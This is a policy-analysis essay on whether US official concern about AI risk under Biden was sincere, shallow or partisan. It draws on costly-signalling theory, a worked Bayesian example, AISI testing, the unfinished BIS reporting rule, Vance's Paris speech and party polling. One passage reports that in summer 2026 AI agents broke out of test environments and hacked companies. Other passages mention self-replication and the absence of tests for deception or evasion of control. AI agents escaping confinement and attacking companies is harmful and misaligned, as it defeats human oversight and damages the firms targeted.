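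Fearon argued that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might deter a less determined sender. Mobilising an army can meet that condition. An expensive step that every government would take does not show which governments are determined.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) described two ways to create such costs. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would damage them at home if they broke it, or sink costs by paying in advance for something such as a mobilisation. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added costs that a sender bears in later instalments and upfront costs that the sender can recover over time. In his experiments, all four methods made a sender more credible when the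 costs were high.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order. Its examples of tied hands include policy statements and public commitments to test models. It counts licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a recoverable cost. Biden's speeches and the companies' pledges are mostly examples of tied hands, while building up a testing institute involved some sunk costs.

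The difference matters when a new president arrives, because a promise ties the hands only of the president who made it. If Biden had cancelled his own AI order, opponents and allies could have accused him of breaking his word. Trump had promised the opposite, so keeping the order would have hurt him more politically than cancelling it. But a trained staff or a working test facility is still there after the election, and the previous administration has already paid for it. Research on executive orders shows much the same pattern, with policies that move assets lasting longer than instructions.

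*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this weakness the "type shift problem". Standard models of signalling assume that each state has a fixed but hidden character, such as aggressive or restrained, which a costly act helps others to infer. But governments change, and so do the aims of individual leaders. A signal that would be convincing if the sender's character were fixed may therefore fail, because the observer needs to know how a future government will behave. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but a promise to test AI models has the same problem.

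Statements can carry information even when the speaker gives up nothing to make them. Fearon noted that such statements can affect the outcome in some kinds of bargaining. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can do more than choose whether to back down, and found that diplomatic statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions. A hostile remark is risky when it may lead its target to arm or look for allies. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI may likewise take a small risk by warning about AI, since the warning can frighten customers and encourage critics. That is a reason to give Biden-era risk language some weight, though less than an act that required a sacrifice would deserve.

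Trump's revocation was also a signal, and an easy one to send. A president who privately feared AI-designed weapons and one who thought the idea absurd would both have had reason to sign Executive Order 14148, so his signing it is weak evidence of which view he held.

### An illustrative calculation

An event favours a reading only to the extent that it was more likely under that reading than under the others. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The formula multiplies each reading's starting probability by the probability of the event if that reading is true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

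The inputs below are invented for illustration. The calculation concerns one risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and starts by treating the three readings as equally likely. Revocation is very likely under all three, because Trump had promised it and disliked much else in the order. It is slightly less likely under the preserved reading, since a president who shared the concern might have kept part of the order.

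| | Preserved | Shallow | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Assumed chance of revocation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Probability after revocation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Assumed chance that the successor keeps testing under another name | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability after revocation and continued testing | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The revocation barely changes the probabilities, so an observer who thought the three readings equally likely on 19 January 2025 should still have thought them about equally likely on 21 January. If Trump had left the order in place, the same assumptions would give probabilities of 0.56 for the preserved reading, 0.28 for the shallow and 0.17 for the partisan. Observers would have learned a good deal from that because it was so unlikely.

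Continued testing has a much larger effect. A successor who shares the concern will probably keep testing, while one who rejects it probably won't, though habit or company requests might keep a programme going. On the assumed figures, continued testing is four times as likely on the preserved reading as on the partisan one, and twice as likely as on the shallow one. If the successor had ended the tests, the probability of the preserved reading would fall to 0.12, the shallow reading would be at 0.37, and the partisan reading would rise to 0.51.

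### Limits of the calculation

The results depend much more on the chances assigned to continued testing than on the revocation figures, provided the revocation figures are all high. Suppose that continued testing had chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, because governments often keep programmes out of inertia. The final probabilities would then be 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and an observer would have learned little. Anyone who uses the method seriously has to defend the three testing figures, and people who disagree about the reversal are likely to disagree about them.

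Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that exactly one reading is true, but the readings can overlap, even for a single risk. Biden's officials could have held a concern weakly while Trump's officials rejected it, which would make the shallow and partisan readings both partly right. Or both parties could have held it weakly, and the concern would pass from one administration to the next without either giving up much for it. Continued testing would fit that last case nearly as well as it fits firm agreement, so the 0.56 might reflect weaker agreement than the word "preserved" suggests.

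Testing AI models doesn't prove that a government is very worried about what they could do, since it may test them to help its own spies or reassure foreign buyers. If it stops testing and starts again after a new model alarms it, the later tests show what it believes now, but are weaker evidence of whether it ever shared its predecessor's concern.

Finally, each risk needs its own calculation. Tests of cyber ability are no evidence about discrimination, since a successor could keep them while ending every federal effort against biased algorithms. Loss of control is the hardest risk to assess, because Biden had done so little about it that Trump had almost nothing to keep or drop.

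## Was the concern shallow?

Trump's revocation could not show whether Biden's officials meant what they had said about AI risk. Their conduct in office is better evidence, and the case that the concern was shallow rests on it. In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

1. A government that firmly believes in a grave risk pays costs to reduce it and makes its measures last.
2. The Biden administration relied on an executive order, voluntary pledges and a small institute.
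3. A successor could undo all of this quickly and at little political cost.
4. So the concern was shallow.

This reasoning relies on the idea of costly signals. Biden also invited a high standard by placing "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely and responsibly in his order. Anyone who took that phrase literally would expect large budgets, hard fights with Congress, and rules that a successor would struggle to remove.

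### How much of the order agencies carried out

The evidence suggests agencies met most of the deadlines in Biden's order, though that evidence is weaker than the White House claimed. Agencies would probably have missed many deadlines if he had issued the order mostly for show.

For *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 tasks and checked each one. They counted a task as implemented only if they found public evidence of it outside the White House's own fact sheets. The table covers tasks that were due and that the White House reported as complete.

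| Time since signing | Reported complete | Confirmed | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 | 11 | 9 |

Agencies may have finished some of the tasks that Stanford HAI could not confirm. Stanford HAI acknowledged that agencies sometimes have good reasons, including national security, to keep details private. At the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due that year on schedule, as Axios (2024) reported. Stanford HAI's published spreadsheet shows that the researchers last updated their findings in June 2024, so that later claim rests on the administration's word.

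In December 2022, the same group had examined two of Trump's first-term executive orders on AI and a 2020 law, and found "weak and inconsistent implementation", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Biden had been president for nearly two years by then, so he was responsible for part of that record. The researchers called progress on the 2023 order "significant and swift", which suggests that AI had become a higher priority inside the government.

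The record is good evidence that officials took Biden's order seriously. But we can learn little from it about how much they would have given up for the order, because writing the reports and plans he had requested took staff time but required few sacrifices from anyone.

### The reporting rule

The order's main requirement for AI companies was to provide information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline.

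That survey was a one-off. To make reporting regular, BIS proposed a rule on 11 September 2024, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024). The process would have had four steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it planned within six months to train a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, or to acquire a computing cluster above a set size.
2. BIS would send questions on the matters listed in the order, including the results of red-team tests.
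3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

In its draft rule, BIS asked for red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which the order had mentioned briefly. However, most of the reasons BIS gave concerned supply. It argued that makers of military equipment would need these models and that the government had to know who could provide them and how reliable they were. It put the danger from hostile states and non-state actors last. This emphasis may reflect the law more than officials' priorities, because the rule, like the order, relied on the Defense Production Act.

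The burden on companies would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) thought the proposed rule was important despite its modest demands. He argued that voluntary pledges let companies share whatever they liked, while the rule would carry possible civil and criminal penalties and let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ask about topics beyond those the rule listed. He expected BIS to put an amended version into force soon, unless a new administration scrapped it.

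The Bureau of Industry and Security apparently never finalized its 2024 proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. An automated index of federal rules still lists it as a proposal, with no final version.

This delay is some of the best evidence that the concern was shallow. BIS took more than ten months to propose the rule, and after the public comment period closed it still had 101 days before Trump took office. During that time BIS finished a far more demanding measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, according to the research firm Kharon, and the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nvidia, the leading American designer of those chips, publicly opposed it.

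An administration that could finish the chip rule in its last days could probably also have finished the reporting rule, which the leading AI companies had not opposed in principle. Officials may have got what they needed from the January survey, or they may have expected Trump to cancel the reporting rule anyway. The chip rule faced the same risk. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the chip rule and that BIS would not enforce it. Finishing the reporting rule might not have saved the reporting duty either, but it would have shown that officials considered it worth the effort.

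### AISI's money and tests

AISI depended on Congress for money. In January 2024 four senators, two from each party, asked for $10 million to set it up (Akin, *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Congress provided the money in March but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, 2025). In May NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that she had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and reduced some programmes (AIP, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024).

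Biden had asked for much more for the following year. Akin's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request* describes a $65 million request for the Commerce Department's AI work. It included a $47.7 million increase, nearly five times AISI's existing budget, for the tasks the order gave NIST, AISI among them. In April more than 80 organisations, companies and universities urged Congress to grant NIST's request in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), but Congress had still not done so by January 2025.

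Biden asked for money and didn't get it, which counts against the view that the concern was shallow. But $65 million was a small sum for a danger that officials described as potentially catastrophic. Sanger (2026), a journalist, called the institute "a small unit" and noted that Britain's equivalent was far larger and more powerful.

AISI's staff did more than its budget might suggest. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Less than eight weeks later, AISI and its British counterpart had tested the biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes'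 first 'joint' test results*, 2024). Both institutes published results in November, but only the US institute made its biological results public.

The institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. According to NIST, the tests covered cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. The institutes compared o1 with four other models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST cautioned that these comparisons measured only relative improvement. They therefore could not show whether o1 was safe to release.

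Either side could easily have ended the agreements, but they survived. The Commerce Department described them as renegotiated in a May 2026 announcement, and a spokesperson said they were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Critics are right that a successor could have undone this part of Biden's work, but Trump's officials chose not to. That choice is better evidence of what they accepted than of what Biden's officials believed.

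### What Congress would not pass

In 2024 members of both parties tried to establish AISI in law, so that no president could abolish it alone. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Its nine sponsors were four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a House version that would also have renamed the institute.

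Industry supported AISI. More than 60 companies, non-profits and universities, including Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to authorise it before the end of the year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved Cantwell and Young's bill by voice vote on 31 July, over the opposition of Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. He objected to NIST's warnings about bias and misinformation, and told the committee that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk. The committee blocked his amendment to rescind Biden's order by 14 votes to 12, along party lines (Communications Daily, *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, 2024). Axios (2024) later reported that no other senator backed his proposal to replace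 the bill with a ten-year moratorium on the order and anything similar. The two reports are consistent if these were separate amendments, and MeriTalk reported that he had offered several.

Cruz did win some votes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the committee adopted an amendment to stop federal agencies from telling developers to design AI "in an equitable way". The committee's bill thus protected the testing institute but limited some federal efforts against AI discrimination.

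After the November election, the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as essential. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "very optimistic". But Axios (2024) reported that the defence bill left out the AI package that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and House speaker Mike Johnson had been negotiating. Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Axios attributed the failure of several AI measures to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December. Its AI provisions, mostly pilot programmes to help the military adopt the technology, were probably the only ones Congress passed in its two-year term, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

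Young said nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the bill, and he was "happy to call it something else" if that would help. He had a stake in saying so, but the list of sponsors partly supports him. A few opponents were enough to stop a widely supported bill at the end of a session, with a new president on the way. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence that Biden's officials did not care whether AISI lasted. Cantwell and Young revived the bill in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

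Even if the bill had passed, AISI would not have been secure, because neither version included dedicated funding. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House AI task force, told NOTUS, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise."

### What Biden did not ask for

Congress can be blamed for the lack of money and of a statute for AISI, but not for the limits of Biden's own proposals. Both AISI bills came from members of Congress and dealt with voluntary standards and testing, and neither would have made the reporting duty permanent. There is little sign that Biden pressed Congress for power to license frontier models or to stop the release of a dangerous one, although his order had asked for advice on regulating models that could help people make weapons.

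His defenders can point out that he had little legal authority to block a release, but he had more authority to collect information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and records from industry. Officials had mostly used it for one-off surveys, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, complained that BIS was using an emergency law in peacetime. Bullock thought the legal objections were weak, because Congress had defined "national defense" broadly and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes such as supplying California with natural gas. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the rule, such as less frequent reports and standardised questions, but didn't object to mandatory reporting.

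Thin authority cannot fully explain why Biden never asked for a licensing law, since a president who lacks a power can ask Congress for it. A failed request would have weakened him politically and left clear evidence of how seriously he took the danger. There was a good reason not to try, however. Republicans such as Young were backing AISI partly because its standards were voluntary, and they might have withdrawn their support if he had demanded licensing. Biden's restraint is therefore consistent with weak concern, but also with sincere concern that he pursued by the route most likely to succeed.

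### Time, and what officials said later

Fourteen months is a short time to build lasting institutions. AISI got its first money from Congress about five months after Biden signed the order, and it published its first test about two months before he left office. Officials who expected a second Democratic term may have thought they had until 2029 to finish the reporting rule. If so, they left it unfinished because they misjudged the election, not because they didn't care about the risk.

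The short time explains less about why officials acted in the sequence they did. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the executive order, so officials had warning before BIS proposed its rule. They could have treated the months before the election as their last chance to act.

Ben Buchanan helped write the 2023 company pledges and advised the Biden White House on AI. "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", he told Sanger, adding that this was why Biden followed them with an order. His account bears on the second step of the argument because it presents the pledges and the order as stages of a planned sequence.

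Buchanan spoke in autumn 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked companies. By then, anyone who had warned about AI had reason to remember those warnings as firm. Buchanan has also consulted for Anthropic and other firms, and was about to publish a book on efforts to control AI. But the White House had from the start presented the pledges as a step toward binding rules, which supports him on this point. The documents from the time give less support to any claim that officials knew what should follow the order.

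### Too much, on uncertain evidence

Some critics made the opposite complaint, that officials took AI risk too seriously. The Republican platform called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation. Cruz saw AISI as the start of a regulatory project based on exaggerated risks. These critics had some evidence. BIS wrote that the reporting threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mainly covered systems that companies had not yet built. Nobody could show in 2023 that such systems would escape human control or help amateurs make weapons.

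If these critics were right, the order was costly, at least to companies, and the case that the concern was shallow is somewhat weaker. But the cost was easy to exaggerate, since eight weeks of one employee's time would hardly have slowed a company spending vast sums on computing power. The equity provisions were more contentious, and they hurt Biden's officials politically by giving opponents a reason to attack the whole programme.

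Uncertainty also weakens the argument's first step. A government can believe that a danger would be grave without believing that it is likely. Suppose one government thinks there is an even chance that the next generation of models will help amateurs make biological weapons, and another puts the chance at 2 percent. Both can truthfully call the risk grave. The first should want the power to block releases, while the second might reasonably start with reports and tests, which cost little and would show whether the danger was growing. Most of what Biden did resembles the second government's policy. His officials may have sincerely believed that the risk deserved study but did not justify heavy costs, though some of their public language made the danger sound more certain than that.

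### The four strands

The shallow reading is worst at explaining officials' concern for American leadership. Biden's officials pursued that aim through the Diffusion Rule, even though it would have limited the sales of powerful American companies. Trump cancelled the rule but kept the aim.

On catastrophic misuse, officials asked companies for test results on biological weapons and software flaws, tested two leading models for dangerous skills, and sought far more money for the work. But they left the reporting rule unfinished and did not seek the power to block a model's release. Their concern looks sincere but moderate, and Congress was only partly to blame for its weak foundations.

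The evidence that officials were sincerely concerned about discrimination, disinformation and jobs is uneven. A January 2025 white paper summarised by Stanford HAI found that agencies had taken significant steps to appoint chief AI officers and to plan for the budget office's rules on federal AI use, which included protections for people's rights. Officials also kept these harms in their definition of AI risk even though doing so made the whole programme easier to attack, which is some evidence of sincerity. There is less evidence either way on jobs and disinformation.

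The case that official concern was shallow is strongest on loss of control. A BIS rule that would have made companies report on self-replication every quarter remained a proposal. The o1 tests covered AI development, which matters if models might one day help to build their successors, but none of the three areas tested was deception or the evasion of human control. Officials may have feared this danger without knowing how to test for it in 2024, but there is little evidence of that fear in their budgets, rules or published tests.

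## Was the concern partisan?

On the partisan reading, Biden's officials meant what they said about AI risk, and official concern ended when they left office because only Democrats shared it. A policy can be called partisan because one party sponsored it, because one party's values shaped its content, or because only one party's voters and politicians shared the worry behind it. Only the last of these makes the worry itself partisan. Republicans and Democrats both want safe bridges, for example, but disagree about who should build them and under which labour rules.

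Executive Order 14110 had partisan sponsorship, since a Democratic president signed it without a vote in Congress and a Republican president revoked it. But every executive order comes from a president of one party, so we can't infer anything particular about AI from that. It is harder to judge whether the order's content was partisan and whether both parties shared the worry about AI risk.

### The promise to repeal

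In December 2023, within two months of Biden signing the order, Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel it on his first day back in office, and in the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Lovelace, 2024).

His party adopted the promise in its platform on 8 July 2024. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences there, between passages on cryptocurrency and space, and left it out of the twenty headline promises. The party called Biden's order "dangerous" and complained that it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. Republicans would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". AI was not yet a top concern for voters that summer, according to Fortune (2024), so the drafters were under little pressure to say more.

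Those two sentences contain two complaints, one about the burden of regulation and one about the values in the order. A person could make the first complaint whatever they thought about race or gender. Neither sentence mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The platform is therefore good evidence of why Republicans disliked Biden's order, but very weak evidence of what they believed about catastrophic risk.

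Some critics also objected to how Biden had made the policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree", as quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. That objection would apply equally to an order that dealt only with bioweapons.

### The order against "woke AI"

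Trump made his clearest statement about values on 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan, when he signed an order setting conditions on the large language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) says these models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

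Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat. His definition of DEI in AI included distorting facts about race or sex, changing the race or sex of people in generated images, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. He cited, as one example, a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

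The legal effect was modest. Trump wrote that government should hesitate to regulate what private AI products do, and confined the rules to federal purchasing. Suppliers could meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model. The budget office could exempt national security systems. A supplier that broke its contract and failed to correct the problem would have to pay for removing its model.

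Trump and Biden both objected to AI that discriminates by race or sex, but they disagreed about what counts as discrimination. Biden feared that models would reproduce existing inequities, while Trump treated some of the ideas used to describe those inequities as contamination. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential" about as loosely as Harris had in London. On discrimination, each party had its own way of talking about risk, and Trump replaced Biden's with his own. The partisan reading fits this part of Biden's order better than any other part.

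### "Trustworthy" before Biden

Trump presented the July 2025 order as building on one he had signed on 3 December 2020, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". The 2020 order required civilian agencies to list the ways they used AI and to follow principles that included making AI safe, secure, understandable and accountable, and respecting privacy and civil rights.

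Trump's February 2019 order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", had already told NIST to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. It also made public trust in AI one of the principles of federal policy. So when Biden put "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in the title of his 2023 order, "trustworthy" was a word Trump had already made official. Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI also followed a precedent set by Trump.

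This continuity is limited, because Trump's first-term orders did not deal with AI-designed weapons or loss of control, which few officials in any country were discussing in 2020. Stanford HAI also found that agencies carried the orders out weakly. Although the orders can't show what Republicans thought of these newer dangers, they do show that Republicans did not object to the language of trust when a Republican used it, and that the idea of government checking its own AI systems did not start with Democrats.

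### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance gave the new administration's fullest early account of its thinking at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He spoke for about fifteen minutes. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he begins by saying that he has come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then makes four main points:

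- The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- Federal policy would favour workers, and AI would make people more productive without ever replacing them.

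One of the two arguments running through the speech is that heavy rules protect companies that already lead a market. Vance said those pressing governments hardest for aggressive regulation were very often companies with an existing advantage. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forces small firms to either pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and that some avoid the problem by blocking European users.

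The other argument is that safety rules can lead to censorship. Vance criticised the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe, but said that protecting a child from a predator is different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He then recalled AI image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He was probably referring to Google's Gemini, which stopped generating pictures of people in February 2024 after an outcry over similar images.

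Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from gaining AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". Near the end of his speech, he recalled holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and compared AI to such weapons, which are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but useful in the right ones. He added that this did not mean abandoning every concern about safety, "but focus matters".

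In these passages, Vance ranked safety below opportunity but did not call safety concerns fictional. He never said which concerns he would keep, and he did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out by AI, or loss of control. The only Biden-era worry he rejected outright was that AI would replace workers.

In *Reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit*, Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, provided that large technology companies did not control them. Brundage admitted that this required reading between the lines. He reached it by elimination, since Vance had played down the other risks. The inference is plausible, but Vance could have named such a rule if he had wanted to signal support for one.

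### The case for Vance's view, and the replies

Business groups and free-market writers welcomed Vance's speech. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised him for moving the discussion away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* presented the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution, which restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. An opinion piece in From the New World went further and accused leading AI companies of pushing fears of human extinction.

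Vance's claim about incumbents has some basis in earlier events. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. A licence is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up.

The claim is weak as a criticism of Biden's order, though. The government estimated that the order's reporting requirement would have applied to at most 15 companies, and a rule that burdens only the largest developers gives them no advantage over the smaller firms it exempts. The large companies also did not consistently ask for regulation. OpenAI opposed a strict safety bill in California in 2024, while Elon Musk, who had a competing AI company and later advised Trump, supported it.

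Brundage agreed that officials should watch for regulatory capture by companies, and said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously. But he noted that people outside the large companies had also given warnings, and that the companies' executives and staff kept raising the alarm under Trump, when they had little to gain from it. He also cited an international scientific report on AI risk that he believed companies had been unable to influence. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes this report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with more than a hundred contributors.

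The images Vance mocked are weak evidence of government censorship, because they came from a company's own design choices and nothing in Biden's order told developers how to portray historical figures. The fear of censorship had a better basis in Harris's definition of AI safety, which included disinformation, because a government that defines harmful falsehood gains some influence over speech. A person could reasonably fear that and still want AI tested for bioweapons risks. Vance's speech left little room for this position, because he used the word "safety" for both speech and weapons risks, as Harris had.

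President Emmanuel Macron of France, the summit's host, defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", as quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But according to CSIS, he dropped the safety focus of the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea in favour of adoption and investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Governments with no connection to the Republican Party were also turning toward growth, so Vance's change of subject is weaker evidence of an American partisan divide than it first seems.

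### Two refusals to sign

The summit ended with a declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted to narrow digital divides, make AI sustainable for people and the planet, and hold a global discussion covering gender equality and linguistic diversity along with safety. They praised the earlier safety summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

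Reuters reported that the American government gave no official reason on the day, and Law Gazette reported that it declined to explain. CSIS wrote that American officials had reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described the explanation about diversity language as widely speculated. That explanation fits the administration's other statements that year, but it remains an inference.

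A government spokesperson explained Britain's refusal to the BBC, saying that the country agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with hard questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's credibility on safe AI.

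Neither refusal to sign in Paris shows that a government had stopped worrying about catastrophic risk. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. The British case also doesn't fit a simple link between party and concern, since a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and a Labour government refused to sign in Paris.

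### What voters of each party say

In opinion polls from before the revocation, Republicans tended to express more concern about AI than Democrats did. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned, according to the Pew analysis reposted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that Democrats had more often chosen one of the other two answers in past years.

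By June 2025 the gap had closed. According to SSRS, a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. So when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, his own voters had been at least as uneasy about AI as Biden's. But Pew's question is broad, so someone worried about censorship, cheating in schools or lost jobs would give the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons.

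Trust in government divides the parties differently. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in late March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey, describes the greater Democratic doubt as new. This trust seems to depend on which party holds the White House, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is.

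Pollsters asked more specific questions in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed citizens from 17 February to 20 March, and ScienceBlog reported the party split on regulation. Fox News polled registered voters from 15 to 18 May. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) gives figures from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled adults, and the Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers only Georgia and ran from 7 to 15 October.

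| Poll | People asked | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech.co, June | Voters | Developers should have to run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Tech.co, June | Voters | Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |
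| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation | About 60% | About 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March | 1,330 citizens | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Los Angeles Times, October | Adults | AI is developing "too fast" | About 75% | About 50% |

Republicans and Democrats are close together on testing and control, but about 20 to 25 points apart on how much government should do and whether development is too fast. Still, at least half of Republicans want more government action in both polls that included the question. The two parties' majorities disagree only on whether to work with other countries.

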